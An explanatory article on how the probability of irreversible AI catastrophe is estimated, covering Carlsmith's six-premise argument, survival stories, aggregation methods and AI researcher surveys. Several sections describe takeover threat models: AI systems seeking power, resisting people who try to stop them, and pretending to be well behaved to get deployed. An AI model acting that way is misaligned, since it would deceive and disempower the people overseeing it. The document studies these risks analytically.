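# Irreversible catastrophe from AI: how its probability is estimated, and whether it can be known beforehand

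## What is being estimated

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its long-term potential. Philosophers and risk analysts have studied such events for decades in connection with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and extreme climate change, and more recently in connection with artificial intelligence. AI systems that match or exceed people at most consequential work might escape their developers' control, enable a malicious user to do enormous damage, or take over so many decisions that people can no longer steer their own societies. Many researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies express the danger as p(doom), their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates vary widely, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they often have different events in mind.

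### The endpoints

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Victims of an "endurable" harm recover or find ways to cope, while a "terminal" harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A life sentence is terminal for one person, and a genocide is terminal for one people. An existential risk is terminal for humankind as a whole, because it threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* takes as its starting point.

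Both definitions cover futures in which people survive. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts them by what gets fixed in place: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw similar lines for AI in particular, and they offer no probability for any of these endpoints:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
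- Unrecoverable collapse: people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose lasting influence over the future and have no means of regaining it.

A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster of any size from which humanity can still restore its prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. Its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The number of deaths does not determine whether a disaster is recoverable. Humanity might recover from a war that killed billions, whereas permanent disempowerment would be irreversible even if it killed nobody.

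The definition of irreversible catastrophe is open to dispute, and the choice of definition affects the probability. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) concludes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, from an impartial standpoint, it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings, possibly artificial ones, replaced humanity. She also notes that some ethical theories do not treat early extinction as enormously bad, although people who hold them may still dread a permanent global tyranny. Disempowerment raises a similar question, since someone who expects machines to run the world kindly may agree that humans will lose control but not consider it a catastrophe.

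### Why an outcome might be beyond repair

Recovering from a disaster takes people, the capacity to rebuild, and enough power to use that capacity. Extinction, which removes the people, is the clearest irreversible outcome. It is also hard to argue for, because people are scattered across the planet, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can partly adapt when institutions fail. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to identify a mechanism that would reach all the survivors, beyond whatever brought down the world's institutions.

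Collapse destroys knowledge, coordination, and the ability to make the tools and machines used to produce other things. A society could recover without recreating today's technologies or governments, and the loss would not be permanent even if recovery took centuries. Grey and Segerie cite an earlier analysis according to which unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. If that is right, nearly all the irreversible risk from AI comes from extinction or disempowerment.

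Disempowerment can leave both people and capacity intact. An AI system might seize control, a small group might do so with AI's help, or institutions might hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until formal human authority has no practical effect. People constantly delegate while keeping the ability to dismiss the delegate, and delegation becomes disempowerment only when they permanently lose that ability. The onset, the point after which an irreversible outcome can no longer be prevented, may therefore come long before visible harm. A society could pass that point when it loses its last working means of overruling AI systems, years before anyone tries to overrule them.

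No empire or dictatorship has ever held power indefinitely, but whether that record carries over to advanced AI is debated. The debate is about lock-in, a state of the world that keeps itself in place indefinitely. Lock-in can be good or bad; permanently entrenched human rights would be a good form. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make extreme forms of lock-in technologically feasible. In their view, AGI would allow someone to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values without error far into the future, and to build institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

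*Weak point in "most important century"*, an earlier essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why past rulers could not do this. Rulers die, and power shifts when successors take over. New generations bring new values, no government can watch everything, and droughts or shortages disrupt even a carefully planned order. Many governments also keep changing their societies in order to improve them. Software, by contrast, need not age. An institution run by software can keep many copies of anything important and use them to undo any alteration, which engineers call error correction. It can also monitor a population far more closely than any police force could. Karnofsky adds that a society that wants lock-in may need only a few years to achieve it, while one that doesn't has to keep refusing it.

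Karnofsky's main doubt is about competition. A government with total control at home could still face attack from abroad, and radical advances in technology do not obviously remove that threat. Rivalry between societies might then keep the world changing forever, as a critique on the blog Overcoming Bias had suggested. But Karnofsky thinks the rivalry could also end in several ways. The first developer of advanced AI might gain a lead equal to centuries of ordinary progress and consolidate power, the major powers might divide up territory by an enforceable agreement, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. He does not claim to know what will happen, and says he is far from confident in his reasoning.

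Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions are feasible. A probability estimate would also have to account for whether anyone would build them and what values they would preserve. The doubt about competition is a stronger objection to a fixed world order than to permanent disempowerment, because AI-run societies could fight and replace one another indefinitely without any of them returning power to humans.

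### The accounting identity

Let C be a specified AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E be an irreversible outcome, meaning at least one of the three endpoints. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The first term covers outcomes that occur through the catastrophe, and the second covers those that occur without it, of which gradual disempowerment is the leading example. As Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise, the equation follows from the rules of probability alone. It does not require the parts to be independent, and it does not provide values for the terms. It is useful for exposing omissions, such as when an analyst studies only catastrophes and so implicitly sets the second term to zero.

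A hypothetical example shows why distinguishing the terms is useful. It compares 1,000 equally likely futures before and after adopting a safety measure that is good at preventing ordinary accidents but less good at preventing the worst ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a recoverable catastrophe | 80 | 20 |
| Futures with a catastrophe that ends irreversibly | 20 | 15 |
| Futures with an irreversible outcome and no catastrophe | 10 | 10 |
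| P(C) | 10% | 3.5% |
| P(E given C) | 20% | 43% |
| P(E) | 3% | 2.5% |

Total risk has fallen from 3% to 2.5%, but the share of catastrophes that end irreversibly has more than doubled because the measure mostly prevented recoverable ones. Someone who tracked only that share would conclude that the measure had backfired. If the measure also makes societies rely more on AI, and the number of futures with an irreversible outcome but no catastrophe rises from 10 to 20 as a result, total risk becomes 3.5%. That is above the original 3%, even though there are about two-thirds fewer catastrophes.

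The three endpoints within E can overlap. If each has a probability of 2%, the probability of at least one is between 2% and 6%, depending on how often they occur together.

### Permanence as a forecast

Extinction is complete once it happens, but calling a collapse or a loss of power permanent is a claim about all of the future. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by some date does not prove permanence, and that an assessor who has measured only "no recovery by 2100" should report only that. Definitions of lock-in can also include a forecast. One of those collected in *What is lock-in?* counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

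Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of most of the future's value. Under this definition, an observer could think that an AI-assisted totalitarian regime was almost certain to last and still not know whether its takeover was a catastrophe, since the regime might yet fall. Her alternative definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of humanity's future (the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability) by a large fraction, which she says could be set at 90% or 50%.

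The choice of definition can change the estimate even when the forecaster's beliefs about the world stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeover a 10% probability and the resulting regime an 80% chance of lasting forever. Suppose also that a lasting regime destroys all future value and a temporary one destroys none. On the first definition, the probability of existential catastrophe is 8%. On the second, it is 10% with a threshold of 50%, because every such takeover qualifies, and zero with a threshold of 90%, because none does.

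Greaves also describes a case called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and AI technology makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and, on the evidence they have, reasonably expects to win. They therefore assign a high probability to recovery, although its actual chance is close to zero. Intuitively, the catastrophe is the takeover, and later discovering the truth would only be bad news about it. But if a catastrophe is defined by how far expected value drops when one learns that an event has occurred, the discovery itself counts as one. Greaves prefers a definition based on what the event would cause, with earlier facts held fixed. She also considers one based on objective chances, which do not depend on what anybody knows.

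### Probability without a track record

A frequency is a count, such as how many of 100,000 insured houses burned last year. A subjective probability is a degree of belief stated as a number, and it can apply to an event that has never happened or can happen only once. Every p(doom) is a subjective probability, as was President Kennedy's estimate, quoted by Greaves, that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even".

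Forecasters often try to ground a subjective probability in a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class of similar past cases. The choice of reference class for AI is contentious. New technologies, extinctions of species and conquests by better-armed societies are all candidates, and their base rates are very different.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred separate events a 10% chance, about ten of them should occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single outcome rarely shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

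A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast after the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common one, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, which is why tournament organisers use such rules.

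### What a p(doom) figure refers to

A p(doom) has a definite meaning only if it specifies an event, an end date and any condition it depends on, and people who quote one often leave out all of these. A commenter in the forum discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that people use the term variously to mean AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by takeover, and the loss of value. Usage also differs from the philosophers' definitions. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

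A hypothetical forecaster gives a 50% probability that developers will build AI of the feared kind by 2050, and 90% by 2100. If they build it, she expects human extinction with a probability of 4% and permanent disempowerment without extinction with a probability of 12%, in either case soon afterwards. Her probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050 is therefore 2%. Her probability that it causes either extinction or disempowerment is 8% by 2050 and 14.4% by 2100, or 16% if the question assumes that such AI is built. All four figures follow from the same beliefs, but a reader who saw only the 2% and the 16% might think they came from forecasters who disagreed about the danger.

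Setting an end date also means choosing whether the catastrophe must begin or be complete by then. If developers lose control of a system in 2095 and the last humans die in 2110, a question about extinction by 2100 resolves as "no", although the catastrophe began before then. An estimate can be conditional on policy as well as technology. Someone who expects governments to step in before the most dangerous systems exist may give a low overall probability of catastrophe but a high probability if nobody intervenes.

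## Estimates built from step-by-step arguments

One way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened is to describe how it would come about, split the story into steps, and give each step a probability. For a story with three steps, A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Every probability after the first is conditional: it assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If A has a probability of 50%, B has 40% once A has happened, and C has 10% once both have, multiplying the three gives a 2% probability that all of them happen. Engineers use the same arithmetic in event trees, which trace how a fault might lead to an accident. People disagree about whether the steps are the right ones, and whether anyone can judge a late step while properly imagining that all the earlier ones have happened.

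### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) set out the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries that an APS system with faulty objectives would seek power, because power helps with almost any objective, and would resist people who tried to stop it.

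The table gives his probability for each premise, conditional on the ones above it, and the running product. The last two columns show how the final probability changes if one premise's probability changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Final answer, 10 points lower | Final answer, 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
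| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
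| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. Changing any one premise by ten points has little effect on the result, but errors in the same direction compound. Lowering the first five premises by ten points each, with the sixth left at 95%, gives 1.8%, and raising them by ten points each gives 12%. When Carlsmith tried his own low-end and high-end values, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new numbers for the premises.

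The two 40% figures lower the product most. The first is for the difficulty of building safe systems. He expects it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power in any situation, but developers need only one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment. A system could hide its faults by pretending to be well behaved, but only if it cared about being deployed and went undetected. The second is for the growth from damage to disempowerment. He points out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of everybody losing power for good. Still, a world that had let things go that far would be in a dire position.

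The 5% covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070, and it excludes those in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. Carlsmith regards it as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might, for example, build a system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also includes the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Assuming that they can be built by then, and keeping his other numbers, raises the estimate to 7.9%. Also assuming strong incentives to build them raises it to 9.9%.

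### The spread among reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the six premises 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, for a total probability of 3.5%. His last figure is lower than Carlsmith's partly because he thought that, in some of these futures, humans ought to have given the systems power anyway. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low". He kept the premise about feasibility, which he put at 85%, and replaced the other five with two steps at 95% each. His result is about 77%, roughly 20 times Tarsney's.

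*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model of Carlsmith's argument, built by the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk). Users set the probability of each of the six premises with a slider and see the running products. They can also use the numbers of any reviewer, or the reviewers' median, which gives a 9.15% probability of catastrophe. The model also fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers, treating them as a sample from a wider range of expert opinion. In that distribution, about 10% of experts would put the probability above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. The project calls this spread of opinions about a probability "meta-uncertainty". The median and the fitted distribution omit a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, and who therefore disagreed with him most deeply about method.

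People often find no particular flaw in a long argument and still don't believe its conclusion. To account for this, the model also has users rate how much risk they would infer from broader considerations, such as the argument that humans could lose their dominant position to a more capable "second species". Users then choose how heavily to weight this outside view against the six premises. Two people can then see whether they disagree about a premise or about how far to trust step-by-step arguments. The model doesn't specify what the weight should be, and the project concedes that merging the two kinds of argument in any deep way seems "pretty much impossible".

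Some of the variation may depend on how far each person has followed the debate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes the arguments as layers: the objections that occur to a newcomer, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. When he discussed the subject with the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants. He now puts his arguments from that time in the bottom layer. In Carlsmith's chain, the objection bears on whether developers will build systems that pursue objectives and whether those systems will seek power. Someone who finds it decisive might give one of those steps 5%, while someone persuaded by the standard reply might give the same step 80%, and that difference alone would change the product sixteenfold. Gowers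 does not claim to have reached the last layer, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They identify four main "survival stories", and doom requires all four to fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
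- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They raise difficulties for each. A technical plateau would have to hold even though AI may help to improve AI. Even if it held, millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. A ban would require rival governments and companies to agree, though each would be tempted to keep developing AI. A serious accident might persuade them, but Cappelen and colleagues note that none of the technological restraints they cite as precedents has lasted a thousand years.

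Cappelen and colleagues don't require an aligned AI to be benevolent; one that was indifferent to people and left them alone would count. But an indifferent AI might still compete with people for resources or resist their control, and if it left for space, companies would resume work on an AI they could use. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues discuss a defence of the alignment story and return to their doubts about AI goals and the record of existing techniques.

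Their objection to oversight is that small risks accumulate. If each year carried an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one failure over a thousand years would be about 63%.

To estimate doom, they multiply the probabilities that each story fails, given that the previous ones have failed. They work through several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
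|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives every story a 5% to 25% chance. It puts the resulting range at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

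Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80% must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on which confidence levels seem reasonable. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 60% chance gets a 2.6% chance of doom, and it isn't obvious that 60% is excessive if 50% is moderate. They also estimate the chance of a different event from Carlsmith's. Their definition of doom covers a few thousand years and includes a drastic fall in population, but it excludes futures in which AI governs while leaving people free in their private lives.

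Restating the steps towards catastrophe as ways of surviving does not by itself change the probability. Restated this way, Carlsmith's numbers give a 35% chance that APS systems aren't feasible, a 20% chance that nobody has a strong incentive to build them, a 60% chance that safe ones aren't much harder to build, and a 74% chance that people avoid or contain the damage. The chance that all four fail is 5.4%, the same as his figure before the last premise.

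The framing matters because people may be reluctant to give high probabilities to speculative claims. Suppose someone won't give any such claim more than 25%. If she is asked about four steps on the way to doom, multiplying her answers gives a probability of doom of at most 0.4%. If she is asked about four ways to survive, her answers imply a probability of doom of at least 32%. Her caution lowers the probability of whichever outcome she has to argue for. Cappelen and colleagues choose their framing partly to shift the burden of proof onto people who doubt the risk.

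Soares's more basic objection was that both calculations treat a single success as enough to save humanity. He thinks it is more natural to assume that survival needs many things to go right. If it needs four, and each has an 80% chance of going right given that the earlier ones did, the probability of survival is 41% and the risk is 59%. Whether he is right depends on how long a success lasts. A permanent ban would be enough by itself, but a thirty-year ban would only postpone the other problems.

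### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the general error he sees in such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that an analyst can make almost any conclusion look improbable by breaking it into enough steps. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously and distinguishes three ways it could apply to his own report.

People may forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which AI is hard to control and one in which it is easy. A scenario has four steps, each with a 90% chance in the hard world and a 10% chance in the easy one. At the outset, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 6.25%. But if the first step happens, that is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely. The correct probabilities for the four steps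 are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to about 33%. Multiplying the initial figures therefore understates the risk by a factor of about five.

People may also be unwilling to give any step a very high probability. If a forecaster never goes above 90%, their estimate cannot exceed about 53% for a six-step argument or 12% for a twenty-step one, even if every step is practically certain.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. Carlsmith agrees, which is why he calls his product a lower bound.

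He replies to the other two charges that the alternatives have the same weakness, but less visibly. A forecaster who gives one number for the whole catastrophe still has to believe that several things will happen, and may forget some of them. Some outcomes do require many conditions, so a low product doesn't prove a mistake. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which give 4.6%. He also rewrote it as a list of ways in which things turn out well. The versions agree, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and says he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Their agreement therefore shows that his beliefs are coherent, but not that they are free of the bias.

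The objection gives a reason to examine each conditional probability, but it does not show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. Soares's three steps avoid the problem of too many stages, but they depend heavily on two figures of 95%, which a critic could ask him to justify.

### Which average to bet on

Giving each step a single number leaves out how unsure people are about that number. In an entry to an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, a health economist argued that this makes the risk look higher than it is. The economist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, about a modified version of Carlsmith's steps with no 2070 deadline. When the spread in their answers was ignored, the survey implied an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

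The economist then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 5,000 runs. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%. Low results were common because a product of probabilities can't be higher than the lowest one. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% doesn't raise the result.

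An arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean used here multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n estimates, and converts the result back into a probability. A single number close to zero pulls it down sharply. The choice of mean makes a large difference when, for example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% in a dangerous world and 0.1% in a safe one, and the two worlds are equally likely.

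- The arithmetic mean is 10.05%.
- The odds are 0.25 and about 0.001. Their geometric mean is about 0.0158, or a probability of 1.6%.

For betting, the arithmetic mean is correct in this case. If the catastrophe were replaced with a harmless, repeatable event and the whole set-up were run 2,000 times, about 1,000 runs would have the dangerous setting and produce 200 events, and the other 1,000 would produce one. The total would be 201 events in 2,000 runs, or 10.05%. Someone who sold one ticket per run at $1.60, paying $100 if the event happened, would take in $3,200 and pay out about $20,100.

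The geometric mean is easier to justify when the two figures are rival opinions about the same world and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the geometric mean of those odds, so the result is the same whether the experts update before or after their views are combined. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities lacks this property in general. But the geometric mean also gives great influence to anyone who is extremely confident. If one expert says 20% and another says one in a million, the combined figure is 0.05%.

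The contest essay describes its simulated results as possible worlds, some safe and some dangerous. If so, the probability to bet on is the arithmetic mean, which the economist found to be roughly in line with the Future Fund's own estimate of 15%, and the 1.6% describes a lopsided distribution. The essay's more lasting point is that the shape of the distribution matters for research, because if the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, it is valuable to find out which kind this is. In the simulation, the most informative question about out-of-control AI was whether a misbehaving system could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to stop it at about three in four, and the other respondents put it at roughly one in two.

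Drawing each step from a different respondent also distorts the distribution. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 81% and 1%, so half the results are below 10% and the average is 41%. Random mixing adds two combinations that neither respondent gave, each with a product of 9%. Three-quarters of the results are then below 10%, and the average falls to 25%. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges for his own premises and warned that the method misses some correlations.

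### When the steps affect one another

A chain also treats each conditional probability as fixed, although people will react to what happens along the way. Carlsmith expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, each of which would change the chances at later steps. His 40% estimate that damage would grow into disempowerment has to average over all of these reactions. The probability might be 20% if the damage arrives slowly over a decade and 60% if it arrives in a month. He says such futures are hard to analyse in detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops.

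A modeller could add the loops, but each would need its own probabilities, and there are no past cases to estimate them from. A model simple enough to calculate may therefore leave out the reactions that decide the outcome, while a more realistic one would contain more guesses. Neither model does much to reduce the chance that the whole argument is flawed. Carlsmith has some of this doubt about his own story, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He adds that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already share the concern.

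The interaction can make a safety measure increase the risk of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better safety technology raises the chance of successful oversight from 20% to 30%, but lowers the chance of a ban from 30% to 10% by preventing alarming accidents. The probability that both fail then rises from 56% to 63%.

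## Surveys of researchers

Carlsmith's estimate is one person's judgement, but a survey can include researchers who have never taken a position on AI risk. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of such surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it questioned researchers who had published AI papers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest of these surveys. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered to pay them to take part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

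Nearly every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (termed "high-level machine intelligence" in the survey), then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The second was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent received one of three versions at random.

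| Event in the question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

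The 5% figure is the median answer, and the direct questions count disempowerment as well as extinction. Headlines reported it as researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability concerns literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Like the headlines, Grey and Segerie leave out disempowerment when they describe the mean answer to the 100-year question, 14.4%, as an extinction risk.

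AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, when the answers were already about 21 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news report, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same figures, rounded.

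Opinion moved much less than the median, which doubled in a little over a year. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Across the three direct versions of the question combined, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. The mean answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

### Why means exceed medians

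The 2023 mean was more than three times the median because some answers were far above the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.4%. If the researcher who answered 70% changes her answer to 20%, the mean falls to 10.4% and the median stays at 5%.

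The median better describes a typical researcher. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right would bet using the mean, just as they would average the risks of a dangerous world and a safe one if they thought each equally likely. Neither figure shows how much respondents disagreed. In the fourth survey, 26% of them put the probability at 25% or more, while 49% put it below 10%.

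### What wording does

The median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment was 5% when the question was general and 10% when it specified loss of control. Loss of control is only one possible cause, so it can't be more likely to lead to that outcome than all AI causes together. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could explain a gap between 47% and 51% in samples of this size, but the medians differed in the same way in 2022. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

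The question about high-level machine intelligence assumes that extremely capable machines will exist, which should, if anything, raise the estimated risk. But the mean probability respondents gave to the worst outcome was only 9%. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and this format may have lowered that figure.

Answers about timing are more inconsistent. In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, and they take such effects as evidence that even a large group's average may be a poor guide to the truth.

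Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something far smaller, partly because members of the public gave much lower answers in one experiment that asked for odds. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of AI also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others, which would be surprising if careful thought led people to much lower estimates.

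### Who replies

With a response rate of 15%, the result could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to answer. In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers the case where they were three times as likely. If 180 of 1,000 invited researchers would put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, and 30% of them replied but only 10% of the other 820 did, the survey would get 54 replies from the worried group and 82 from the rest. The worried group would then make up 40% of respondents, although its true share is 18%.

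AI Impacts thinks a bias that large is unlikely. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people dropped out at the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as the whole group, 5%.

This last check makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the 5% figure, but it could still be too high because too few sceptics replied. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, just under half. The much larger number who never opened the survey are harder to assess. Some known gaps in the sample would have lowered the estimates instead.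 For example, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher estimates.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to being asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and said that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. However, the three direct versions of the question do not ask for that assumption, and each drew a larger share of answers at or above 10% than the version that does.

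Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This problem is more serious because a respondent who answers 5% gives no reasoning to examine, whereas readers who reject Carlsmith's estimate can identify the premise they disagree with. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit.

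Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that people have often assumed nobody working in AI is worried. It also says that policymakers must act on guesses about the future anyway. It regards the numbers as rough estimates and thinks they are more a reason for closer analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

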